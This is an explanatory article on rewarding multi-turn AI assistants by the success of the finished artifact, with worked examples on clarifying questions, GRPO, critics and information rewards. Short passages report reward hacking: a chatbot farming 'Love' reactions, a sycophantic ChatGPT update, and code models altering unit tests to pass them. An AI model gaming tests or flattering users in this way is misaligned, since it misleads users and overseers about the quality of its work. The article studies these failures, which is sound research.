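# Rewarding collaborative AI assistants by the success of the finished work

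## What does it mean to reward a conversation by its finished product?

Current AI assistants run on large language models, which are programs that continue text, and people use them mostly through conversation. Many of these conversations are meant to produce an artifact, which is a finished product such as a function, a web page, a report or the answer to a problem. This often takes several turns because people rarely say everything they want at the start, and some don't know it yet.

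Trainers can score a conversation between an assistant and a user bluntly, by waiting until the work is done and grading only the result. For example, a computer can run a function against tests, or compare the solution to a maths problem with the correct one. The procedure that produces the grade is called the check. A terminal reward is a single training score given at the end of the conversation, with no scores for the separate turns.

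Grading the finished product is appealing because users want code that works. But the grade doesn't measure how much of the user's time the work took or how well the user understands the result. An assistant might also earn a high grade by doing work or making decisions that users wanted or needed to handle themselves.

The training method is reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write down the right replies. An assistant has a policy, a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. The reward is a number that rates how well a conversation went. Trainers use the policy to produce many conversations, then adjust it so that replies in high-scoring conversations become more likely and replies in low-scoring ones less likely.

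An early telephone system called NJFun is small enough to show the whole procedure. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2002. NJFun helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. It had to identify the activity, place and time of day each caller wanted, using an unreliable speech recogniser. At 42 points it could choose between two actions, such as asking an open or a narrow question, or confirming what it had heard or moving on. That makes 2^42 possible policies. During training it chose at random while 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls. A call received a reward of +1 if the system finally queried its database with exactly the three items in the caller's assignment, and -1 otherwise. Every earlier step received zero. The researchers used the logs to estimate which action at each point tended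 to lead to a higher final reward, and built those actions into the system.

With 21 new callers, completion rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance). None of the callers' five ratings, such as how easy the system was and whether they would use it again, changed significantly, and the score did not include these opinions. So a score given only at the end can shape the middle of a conversation without much change in what callers think of the system.

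### Scoring a reply and scoring a conversation

Much of the training that turned language models into assistants scored one reply at a time. In the common version, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes this from training over many turns. With single replies, the episode begins with a prompt and ends as soon as the model has answered, so training maximises the expected score of one reply, E[r(a)]. With many turns, training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where s_t is the situation at turn t, a_t is what the model does in it, and γ makes later rewards count a little less. With a terminal reward, every term of that sum except the last is zero.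 In the customer service setting of *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the rewarded outcome might be a resolved complaint or a purchase.

A conversation is scored as a whole, rather than by adding up scores for each reply, because good replies don't always make a good conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give an example in *COLLABLLM*, a method for training assistants over several turns. A user wants an engaging article, and the assistant drafts an introduction, then lists some conclusions. Each reply is helpful in isolation, but the article isn't coherent. Scoring each reply separately works even less well for clarifying questions, which help only in later turns. As *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out, an assistant trained on a single-turn reward therefore has no incentive to ask them.

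Scoring the whole conversation removes that bias, but a single score for ten turns does not show which turns earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. This kind of training also takes more conversations than trainers can practically hold with real people, so they use a language model to simulate the user. The training in *MIMESIS* (2026) is typical of current practice. For each task, the assistant holds a group of complete conversations with a simulated user that does not change during training, and task rewards determine which replies to reinforce.

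### The success formula

The score itself fits on one line. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, slightly simplified:

R(t, g) = S(Extract(t), y_g)

Here t is the full transcript of both sides of the conversation, and g is the user's goal. The reference y_g represents that goal in a form a computer can use. For a maths problem, it is the correct answer. For a document, it may be a reference artifact, a finished example of what the user wants. For code, it is usually a set of tests, which any correct function will pass however it is written. S compares the artifact with the reference and returns 1 for right, 0 for wrong, or a number in between for partial success or similarity. Wu and colleagues add terms for length and engagement when they train, but the line above covers only success.

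Extract determines which part of a conversation counts as the finished product. This matters because a transcript may contain three drafts of a function, an apology and a half-finished alternative. One solution is to require a fixed format. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer to certain maths problems in a designated place, such as a box, where a simple rule could find it. Another is to have the assistant submit its answer. In the tasks that Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed for training collaborative assistants in *SWEET-RL*, the conversation ends when the assistant gives its final solution or after ten rounds. A third is to have a language model read the transcript and find the answer. Wu and colleagues instruct theirs to judge only the last answer if the assistant gave several, and to ignore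 the rest of the interaction when it rates correctness.

Anything in the conversation that Extract leaves out cannot affect the reward. If one user corrects the assistant eight times and dictates half the code, and another types one sentence and gets the same function, both conversations earn the same score. The score is also the same whether the user ends up able to maintain the function or has no idea how it works.

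### What the assistant cannot observe

The formula uses both g and y_g, but the assistant receives neither. The goal is available to the user and the check but hidden from the assistant, which has to work it out. Zhou and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions by someone who has only some of the relevant facts. The assistant can observe the conversation so far. The hidden part, such as a reference solution, is fixed from the start. The reward may depend on both, but the policy can use only the conversation.

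During training, the assistant has access to the conversation but not the reference. The simulated user has access to both, and can answer questions from the reference without handing it over. The check uses only the reference and the artifact the conversation produced. The assistant receives a score but never sees the goal, even afterwards. Because goals differ from task to task, memorising them doesn't help with the next one. A habit that raises the score across thousands of tasks has to be more general, such as finding out what the user wants before writing.

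For example, suppose a user asks for a function that counts how often each word occurs in a text, but doesn't say whether "The" and "the" count as the same word, or whether "well-known" is one word or two. Four different functions fit the request, and the tests accept only one of them. Assume that each of the four is equally likely to be the accepted one, that the user answers questions truthfully, that each question settles one choice, and that the assistant makes no programming mistakes.

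| What the assistant does | Functions still possible | Expected terminal reward | Expected score if the tests grade only the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the function at once | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asks about one choice, then writes | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asks about both, then writes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the tests grade only the first reply, a question earns nothing because it contains no code, so guessing scores better than asking. This is the harshest version, since a human grader might give the question some credit. With a terminal reward, which grades the finished code, the best policy is to ask about both choices.

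The gain from asking depends heavily on the even odds. If nine users in ten wanted the same option on each choice, an assistant that chose the usual options without asking would pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and asking both questions would add only 0.19. The terminal reward would still favour asking both, even if the gain were 0.01, because the formula includes no penalty for taking up the user's time.

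### Success minus costs

Researchers were charging for the user's time in the 1990s. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to evaluate the telephone dialogue systems of the day:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ w_i · N(c_i)

The first term represents task success, where κ measures how often the information exchanged by caller and system matched what the task required, corrected for chance matches. Each c_i is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of "repairs", which are utterances spent correcting misunderstandings. N puts κ and the costs on a common scale. The weights α and w_i come from a linear regression that predicts callers' answers to a satisfaction survey from task success and the costs.

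Walker and colleagues worked through an invented case with two train-timetable systems. System A confirms each item explicitly ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?"), while System B builds its confirmation into the next question. A gets the information right more often, with a mean κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its dialogues average 27 repair utterances to B's 10. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so A scores lower overall, at -0.44 against B's +0.44, despite being more successful. The data are hypothetical, and the gap is not quite significant (p < 0.07), so the case is not evidence about real callers, but it shows that the ranking can flip once repairs are counted.

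PARADISE was soon used for training as well as evaluation. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, first published in 2000, Walker (2011) used a PARADISE score as the terminal reward for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. Walker had considered three simpler rewards, user satisfaction, task completion and user effort, but argued that none was enough on its own. Constant requests for confirmation, for example, lower satisfaction without necessarily raising completion, while satisfaction alone leaves out whether the system helped the user complete a task. When Walker fitted the weights on 219 calls by 73 people, the callers' belief that they had completed the task got a weight of 0.27, and the quality of speech recognition got 0.54. The whole function accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction, which is useful, though most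 of the variation came from factors the function didn't measure.

The idea that success alone is an incomplete score is about thirty years old and was never obscure. Most studies that evaluate task-oriented dialogue systems follow PARADISE, according to the review *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020). In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) adapted PARADISE to language-model assistants and found sessions with the same quality rating that differed by a factor of about 70 in the amount of text written and read.

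### Why trainers like the check anyway

One reason to reward the finished product is that it can save money. NJFun needed 54 people to produce 311 calls. Today's trainers can generate conversations with a simulated user and run the tests by machine, without human callers. The 2020 review calls automatic evaluation "quick, cheap, and objective". It is also repeatable. The same function run against the same tests should get the same score next month, while a person filling in a survey might give a different one.

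The stronger reason is that flattery raises ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on predictions of whether users would give a reply a heart, the "Love" reaction. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily collected 28% more of them than the baseline, but its tone turned bubbly and its measured helpfulness dropped. When this kind of training was pushed too far, the model learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", since people tend to leave a heart when a chat ends warmly. OpenAI had a similar problem with an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and please its users. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, one of several changes that may together have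 made the model sycophantic. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in general. A reward model trained on preferences learns to give higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views, and further training then amplifies the agreement.

How warmly an assistant presents a function doesn't affect whether it passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules instead of learned reward models. The company had seen that learned reward models are open to reward hacking, where the model being trained scores highly without doing what its trainers intended, and that they are expensive to retrain.

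Rule-based checks are harder to flatter, but models can still cheat them. Models that write code have subtly altered unit tests in order to pass them, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes, so the DeepSeek-V3 report makes too broad a claim when it calls rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For an essay or a page design, there may be no tests to run. The check is then often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the result, and presentation can sway such a judge in ways that it can't sway a test.

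## How can one final score teach an assistant to ask questions?

In the word-count example, the best policy is to ask about both choices before writing the function. Training has to find that policy from final scores, but an assistant can pass either because it asked or because it guessed well. Trainers can estimate how much each turn contributed to the final score by comparing whole conversations, simulating what follows each reply, or training a second model to score every turn. Many trainers also reward asking itself, so an assistant that asks more after training may not have learned to do so from the success of the finished work.

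### Comparing whole conversations

*MIMESIS* trains its assistants with a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several conversations about the same task. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the conversations differ. A short formula turns their scores into "advantages":

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

r_i is the score of conversation i, so a positive advantage means that the conversation scored above the average for attempts at the same task. Training raises the probability of everything the assistant wrote in conversations with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. The update excludes the user's messages, since the policy didn't generate them. A cap on the size of each update, and usually a penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the model, keep the changes small.

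Suppose the assistant attempts the word-count task eight times. In two conversations it asks both questions and passes. In the other six it writes the function right away, and two of those guesses happen to be right. Four of the eight conversations pass, so the mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| What the assistant did | Conversations | Score | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
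| Asked both questions, passed | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrote at once, guessed right | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrote at once, guessed wrong | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Asking averages +1, while writing at once averages (2 − 4) / 6, or about −0.33, so on balance the update favours asking. But it reinforces the two lucky guesses as strongly as the two careful conversations, because GRPO cannot detect luck. It relies on averaging over thousands of groups, since guessing passes only a quarter of the time.

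The final score also fails to separate good questions from pointless ones within a conversation. If one of the careful conversations had included a question about what the user had for lunch, that question would get +1 too. Good questions can also be penalized for bad code. Suppose one of the two careful conversations fails because of a programming slip. Three conversations now pass and five fail, so a pass scores +1.29 and a failure −0.77. Asking averages +0.26 and writing at once −0.09, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.33 to 0.34. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, use the term "honorable failures" for such cases, where the assistant finds out what the user wants but then makes a mistake in carrying it out.

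If all eight conversations fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Kong and colleagues counted how often this happened early in training. With one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 31% of groups had identical scores on ColBench, the collaborative tasks by Zhou and colleagues from the previous section, and 76% did on a benchmark of long customer service conversations.

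GRPO also can't reinforce a question that the assistant never asks. If a policy asks a question in one conversation out of a hundred, only about 8% of groups of eight conversations will contain one. In the other 92%, training only compares guesses with each other. This greatly affects how much asking a success score can produce.

### Simulating the next few turns

Wu and colleagues score each reply by what is likely to come of it. At a given point in the conversation, they take a candidate reply, let the assistant and a simulated user continue from there several times, and average the scores of the resulting conversations. They call this average the multiturn-aware reward:

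MR(m_j | h_j, g) = E[ R*(h_j, m_j, f | g) ]

In this formula, m_j is the candidate reply at turn j, h_j is the conversation before it, g is the user's goal, and f is a simulated continuation. R* scores the whole conversation, and E is the average over possible continuations. Wu and colleagues estimate this average from three continuations, stopping each one after a window of w further turns, where a turn is a user message plus the assistant's response. They mostly use w = 2.

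A window that is too short gives low scores to the questions that take longest to lead to successful work. In the word-count example, suppose a candidate reply asks whether "The" and "the" are the same word. With w = 1, the user answers, the assistant asks about hyphens, and the simulation stops. There is no function yet, so the success score is zero. With w = 2, the user also answers the second question and the assistant writes a function that passes, so the first question earns a 1.

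Looking ahead doesn't remove luck either. If the candidate reply is a function that happens to match what the user wanted, it also earns a 1. If it is the wrong function, the simulated user may point out the mistake and the assistant may fix it inside the window, which again earns a 1. So where users reliably correct bad drafts, success alone gives the assistant little reason to ask first, because guessing differs from asking only in the extra work of correcting the draft.

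Wu and colleagues include that cost. Their full score for a conversation is:

R* ≈ success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge score

The middle term subtracts a penalty for each token (a word fragment) that the user has to read or write, up to a total of 1. The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005 for code and maths, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses 0.5, half the value of a correct answer. For documents, which are long anyway, λ is 0.0001. The last term is a rating between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge for qualities such as engagement. Together, these two terms can change the reward by as much as 2, while success on a right-or-wrong task can change it by only 1.

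The judge term rewards questions fairly directly. Wu and colleagues' interactivity rubric gives its top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". Their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, also tells the assistant to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. An assistant trained this way has at least three reasons to ask questions: asking helps with the task, it raises the judge's score, and the system prompt calls for it.

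Wu and colleagues use the rewards to rank candidate replies to the same conversation. One of their training methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of these replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In their prepared coding data, the preferred replies averaged a reward of 0.49 and the rejected ones 0.21.

In one of their coding cases, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a language-processing library, but leaves several choices open. Reply A writes code immediately and makes assumptions that the user didn't ask for, such as removing common words. Reply B asks about the user's preferences. A judge that rates the immediate helpfulness of each reply scores A higher because it looks more complete. Both replies get zero for immediate success, because A's code is wrong and B contains no code. Adding the length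 and engagement terms puts B slightly ahead. Only the look-ahead reward gives B a clear lead, particularly with windows of two or three turns, because the simulated conversations after B end in working code.

Wu and colleagues trained assistants on a document-writing task with six different rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply: one used a judge's rating of helpfulness, another used success, and the third used success plus the length and engagement terms. The other three used the full score with windows of one, two and three turns. The look-ahead versions did better on document quality, length and interactivity, and longer windows generally helped. Since one of the immediate rewards contained the same terms as the look-ahead rewards, this is good evidence that looking ahead itself helps. But the main text reports no version that combines look-ahead with success alone, so we can't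 tell from this comparison how much the assistant would ask without the judge and the length penalty.

The habit of asking carried over to other material. Wu and colleagues took an assistant trained only on coding conversations and tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions, each labeled ambiguous or clear, about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. It had learned partly to ask when asking helps and partly just to ask more often.

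### A critic that knows the answer

Simulating continuations for every candidate reply takes a lot of computing. SWEET-RL avoids this by training a critic, a second language model that scores individual turns. The critic has access to the reference solution, which makes scoring much easier. For example, if the reference function ignores capital letters, the critic can give a high score to a question about capital letters.

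The critic estimates the advantage of a reply, here defined for a single turn:

A(o_t, a_t, c) = Q(o_t, a_t, c) − V(o_t, c)

The conversation so far is o_t, the reply is a_t, and c is the hidden reference. Q is the score the assistant can expect if it gives this reply and then carries on as usual. V is the score it can expect from this point, averaged over the replies it might give. A reply's advantage is Q − V. If the assistant passes the word-count task half the time, V is 0.5 at the start. If it asks the first of two questions and follows up properly, it is certain to pass, so that question's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. A wrong guess that ends the conversation scores 0, so its advantage is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

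Nobody labels individual turns, so the critic has to learn these numbers from final scores. Zhou and colleagues start from recorded conversations, 15,000 of them for the programming task, and pair up conversations about the same task in which one scored higher than the other. They train the critic with the Bradley-Terry objective, which comes from statistical work on ranking things by paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the first conversation is the better one to:

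P(first is better) = σ( β × [sum of A over its turns − sum of A over the other's turns] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference into a probability, and β sets how sharply that probability changes with the difference. If the critic's scores for the turns of the winning conversation add up to 1.0, and those of the losing one to −0.5, then with β = 1 the critic gives the actual winner a probability of σ(1.5), or 82%. Training adjusts the critic to raise this probability.

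A single pair can't show which turn made the difference, because only the sums of the turn scores matter. The turn scores become meaningful because one critic has to fit thousands of pairs. Scoring a kind of question highly helps the critic predict the winner only if that kind appears more often in winning conversations than in losing ones.

The critic's score also has an unusual form. Zhou and colleagues could have added a new component that outputs a number, but they use the probabilities that a language model already computes:

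A = (1/L) × Σ log [ π_critic(token | conversation, c) / π_ref(token | conversation, c) ]

L is the number of tokens in the reply, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the critic from before its training. A reply scores well if the trained critic assigns it a higher probability than the frozen copy does. Dividing by L keeps length from dominating the score. When Zhou and colleagues left out this division, the assistant's replies kept getting shorter and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

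In the second stage, the assistant produces 16 candidate replies at each turn of the recorded conversations. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains the assistant to prefer a random reply from the top half to a random one from the bottom half. This stage needs no new conversations with users, real or simulated.

On the programming task, the resulting assistant succeeded 40.4% of the time. The same model trained on pairs of whole conversations, without a critic, reached 34.4%. The critic needed the reference solution. When it had only the conversation, the resulting assistant succeeded 31.2% of the time, which was worse than having no critic. The critic also needed many examples, and with 3,000 training samples SWEET-RL still did worse than the method without a critic. Zhou and colleagues also tried an untrained LLM judge that had the reference solution, but the length and format of replies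 easily swayed its judgments of whether they helped.

Even a perfect critic would reward lucky guesses, because a function that matches the reference is correct however the assistant arrived at it. As with GRPO, that credit averages out over many tasks because the assistant can't know in advance which guesses will match. The critic's advantage over GRPO is that it can credit a good question in a conversation that later went wrong.

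SWEET-RL gives no bonus for asking questions and no penalty for length. Its training signal comes entirely from final scores and reference solutions, so it is better evidence of what rewarding success alone can teach than the results of Wu and colleagues. However, Zhou and colleagues report how often the assistant succeeded, not how often it asked questions. Their starting model could also already benefit from conversation, since being able to talk to the simulated user raised its success rate from 6.9% to 22.4% before any training.

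*MIMESIS* uses a different kind of hindsight. After a conversation, a coaching model reads each reply, the simulated user's next message and the private thoughts that the simulator generated with that message. It then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the assistant rereads the reply with the note, and training gives the most extra weight to the words that the note makes more likely. Adding coaching to GRPO raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09 across nine simulated users that the assistant hadn't trained with. The gain is small, but it appeared with all nine.

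### Paying for information

A good question can also earn its reward immediately, through what the answer reveals. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method called IGPO that gives each turn the following credit:

c_t = log P(success | conversation up to turn t) − log P(success | conversation up to turn t − 1)

In the word-count example, each answer doubles the chance of passing, so each question earns a reward of log 2, about 0.69. According to the survey, this method is difficult to use because the trainer needs a reliable estimate of the chance of success at every turn, and many tasks don't have one.

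InfoPO avoids the estimate by measuring whether the user's answer changed what the assistant did next. Kong and colleagues take the reply that the assistant actually wrote after hearing the answer, and compute how probable it was. They then replace the answer with the placeholder "No information found" and compute the probability of the same reply again:

r_t = average over the next reply's tokens of [ log π(token | with the answer) − log π(token | without it) ]

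If the user says that "The" and "the" are the same word, and the assistant then converts the text to lower case, the answer probably made that line of code much more likely. The question that prompted the answer therefore gets a high reward. If the user says "whatever you think is best" and the assistant writes what it would have written anyway, the question gets almost no reward. The method needs no extra conversations, though training took about 1.6 times as long on average.

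Kong and colleagues add this information reward to the ordinary GRPO advantage, with a weight that depends on how much the final scores vary within a group. The weight is largest when all the conversations in the group have the same final score, which makes the GRPO advantage zero. As the final scores spread out, the weight falls and they become the main training signal.

They also prove that success requires a minimum amount of information. If the user wants one of M equally likely things, an assistant that is wrong with probability at most δ must collect at least

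log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) measures the uncertainty that remains about whether the assistant is right. With the four possible word-count functions and no errors allowed, this comes to log 4, which is exactly what two yes-or-no answers can supply. With δ = 0.75 it comes to zero, since blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. The theorem sets a floor and no more. An assistant can learn everything it needs and still write broken code.

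On ColBench's programming task, the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded 15.3% of the time before training and 43.9% after training with InfoPO. The best of three competing reinforcement learning methods brought it to 36.1%. During InfoPO training, conversations first got longer and then more efficient. The information rewards became concentrated in the first few turns, so the assistant had learned to clarify before acting. With UserRL, one of the competing methods, conversations got shorter from the start of training, often because the assistant committed to a solution before it knew enough.

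A reward for information could encourage vague questions such as "Can you tell me more?", because they draw long answers. Kong and colleagues checked the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards and found that 58.8% were questions about a specific detail relevant to the task, while 12.4% were generic questions. When they fixed the weight of the information reward instead of letting it decrease in favor of success, generic questions became much more frequent and conversations grew longer.

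In InfoPO, the model being trained also computes its own reward, so the scoring changes during training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model instead. The paper's information reward is how much the user's answer raises the probability that the frozen copy assigns to the correct final answer. In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years. When the assistant asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year and the assistant finds the right figure, but when it asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request and the assistant gives a wrong figure.

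When Li and colleagues let the model in training compute its own reward instead of using the frozen copy, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87%, and its answers were much worse. This suggests that InfoPO could have a similar problem, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues tested the change inside their own formula, which tracks the correct answer, while InfoPO tracks the assistant's next reply.

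*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) combines information rewards with looking ahead. It trains a model to ask questions by simulating three questions and answers in a row. The first question earns a reward for the information it is expected to provide, and all three count towards a reward for reaching the correct guess.

### How much asking comes from success itself?

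The experiments by Li and colleagues give the clearest answer because they compare training with and without the optional parts of the reward. Their test has 1,952 questions about financial reports, most of them clear and some ambiguous. The model first learned from about 1,300 example conversations but still asked nothing in the test. Li and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, using a success score that measures how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct one. The optional parts are the information reward and an ambiguity bonus, which relies on labels in the training data. The bonus is +0.3 for asking when a request is ambiguous, and −0.3 for not asking then or for asking when the request is clear.

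| Reward during training | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Success only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Success + information | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Success + ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Rewarding success alone taught the model, which had asked no questions before, to ask a few, and it did so more than twice as often on ambiguous requests as on clear ones. But it still guessed in over 90% of the cases where it should have asked, so most of the improvement in its answers must have come from something other than asking. The model began asking often only with the ambiguity bonus, which rewards any question at the right moment, whether or not the question is good. The information reward made the questions more useful, improving the answers nearly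 as much as the bonus did with far fewer questions. These figures come from single training runs, so the small differences may not mean much, but the jump from 8.7% to 76.3% is hard to attribute to chance.

A success score does much more for an assistant that already asks. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on examples that interrupt the reasoning with questions to the user at points where the model was unsure. On maths problems with vague opening requests, the model then averaged 1.22 turns with the simulated user and got 9.7% of the answers right. Further training using GRPO, with success as the only reward, raised these figures to 2.04 turns and 27.5%.

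The two results fit how GRPO works, since it can only reinforce questions that the model already asks. Li and colleagues' model asked almost none at the start, while Chen and colleagues had supplied questions beforehand. The tasks differ too. Every request in the maths experiment was vague, so questions were nearly always worth asking, but only 16% of the financial questions in Li and colleagues' data are ambiguous. Rewarding success seems to work well for strengthening a useful habit of asking questions, but poorly for starting one.

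The added terms don't work without the success score. When Kong and colleagues removed that score from InfoPO and kept only the information reward, which an assistant can earn without finishing the task, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.319 over 13 measures, no better than the 0.326 it had before training. With both, it averaged 0.481.

The terms added to the reward also affect how many questions the assistant asks. Chen and colleagues' full reward gives a correct answer a bonus if the assistant asked a question first. The bonus grows with how helpful a judge finds the questions and shrinks with their number. Compared with rewarding success alone, this raised accuracy from 27.5% to 32.7% and shortened the average conversation from 2.04 turns to 1.80. With only the helpfulness part, the assistant asked too many questions, and conversations averaged 2.63 turns. Accuracy fell to 25.1% when the bonus included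 only the part that discourages extra questions, because the assistant answered too early.

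## What do unit tests and answer matching verify?

In the word-count example, a success reward can train an assistant to ask about hyphens only if the final score depends on how the function treats them. Otherwise, asking doesn't increase the reward, even if the user cares about the answer. The tests that determine the score are usually unit tests. Each runs the function on one input and compares the output with the expected one.

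### A function of up to 50 lines

The SWEET-RL and InfoPO experiments both used ColBench's backend programming task. Zhou and colleagues give the assistant the name, inputs and general description of a Python function up to 50 lines long. The description leaves out details such as which conditions matter and what to do in unusual cases. A simulated user, who can read the reference code, answers questions briefly in plain language but never writes code. The assistant has up to 10 rounds to submit its function, which earns a reward of 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

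Zhou and colleagues also used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to write the tasks. They prompted it to produce functions, descriptions and tests inspired by excerpts from the internet, and kept a task only if the function passed its own tests. This gave them 10,000 tasks for training and 1,000 for testing, and they inspected the 1,000 by hand. The filter removes tests that contradict the reference function, but it can't remove tests that are too easy, because the reference function passes those as well.

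One task asks for a function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe. The reference code returns True if the data already mark the tribe as recognised, or if any entry in a list of statistics has an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25 and includes three particular documents. The assistant trained with SWEET-RL spent several rounds asking about the ratio, the documents and how the conditions combine. The simulated user kept replying that it wasn't sure of the exact ratio, and the final function left the ratio out. The function also looked for an entry named "recognized" instead of "recognised_tribe" and searched for the documents in the wrong place, so it always returns False on data in the reference's format. The untrained model asked fewer questions and learned the 25% figure, but its function wrongly treated the list of statistics as a single record. Sensible questions therefore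 don't guarantee a pass, because the tests also depend on details of the data format that may never come up in the conversation.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Functions that passed all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no conversation | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, no conversation | 27.6% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 34.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitating successful conversations | 40.9% | 28.2% |
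| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on pairs of whole conversations | 48.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | 56.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before training | 48.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, SWEET-RL | 60.2% | 45.6% |
| o1-mini | 43.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 40.4% |

Conversation makes a large difference for every model that Zhou and colleagues tested both with and without it. General programming skill seems to matter less than one might expect. o1-mini, which OpenAI built to reason about problems such as maths and code, scored well below GPT-4o.

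Later scores are similar. In the 2026 experiments by Kong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 passed all ten tests on 40.3% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on 38.2%, while two small models trained with InfoPO reached 42.6% and 43.9%. Their simulated user was a different model from the one in the table, so the results are only roughly comparable. The user's behaviour also affects the score. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini scored 50.3 on the same task with a cooperative simulated user and 45.4 with an impatient one.

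### Nine tests out of ten

The two columns of the table correspond to two possible rewards. If p_i is 1 when the function passes test i and 0 when it fails, then:

average = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_10) / 10

all-or-nothing = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_10

A function that always passes nine of the ten tests gets 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Either score could mislead a user. The failed test might cover an input that never comes up, or it might cover the case the user wanted the function for.

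The averages also show how far the failed functions were from passing. With SWEET-RL, 59.6% of the 8B model's functions failed at least one test, and those functions passed about 27.5% of their tests on average. At most three in ten of them could have passed nine of the ten tests, so most failed more than one.

Averaging test results gives a more informative training signal than an all-or-nothing score. If eight attempts at a task each pass between two and nine of ten tests, an all-or-nothing score gives them all zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from, while an average score still favours the better attempts. But averaging also rewards functions that don't work at all. If four of the ten tribe tests expect the answer False, a function that always returns False earns 0.4.

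Averaging also weakens the reward for asking. Suppose three of the ten word-count tests depend on capital letters, three on hyphens, and four on neither. As before, the user is equally likely to want each option.

| What the assistant does | Expected all-or-nothing score | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the function at once | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Asks about capitals, then writes | 0.50 | 0.85 |
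| Asks about both, then writes | 1 | 1 |

Asking both questions adds 0.75 to the all-or-nothing score but only 0.30 to the average, because a wrong guess still passes the easy tests. If the reward also includes a penalty for length, the penalty can more easily cancel out the smaller gain.

### Which questions can earn a reward?

Suppose that none of the ten tests contains a hyphen. Asking about capitals still raises the all-or-nothing score from 0.5 to 1, but asking about hyphens adds nothing because both versions of the function pass. In general, the success reward for a question is the expected score with the answer minus the expected score without it. The reward is zero if every test gives the same result whichever way the user answers.

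Unit tests don't measure many of the things that programmers care about. Two functions that return the same output for every test input get the same score, even if one has clear variable names and the other uses x1, x2 and x3. An assistant therefore earns no reward for asking whether the code should match the style of the user's other files, whether a colleague will have to maintain it, or whether the user would prefer a well-known library to 40 lines of new code. With a length penalty, those questions lower its reward. Tests do check the names they use, such as the name of the function, and any quality that someone turns into a test, such as a limit on running time.

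### Small gains on BigCodeBench-Chat and MATH-Chat

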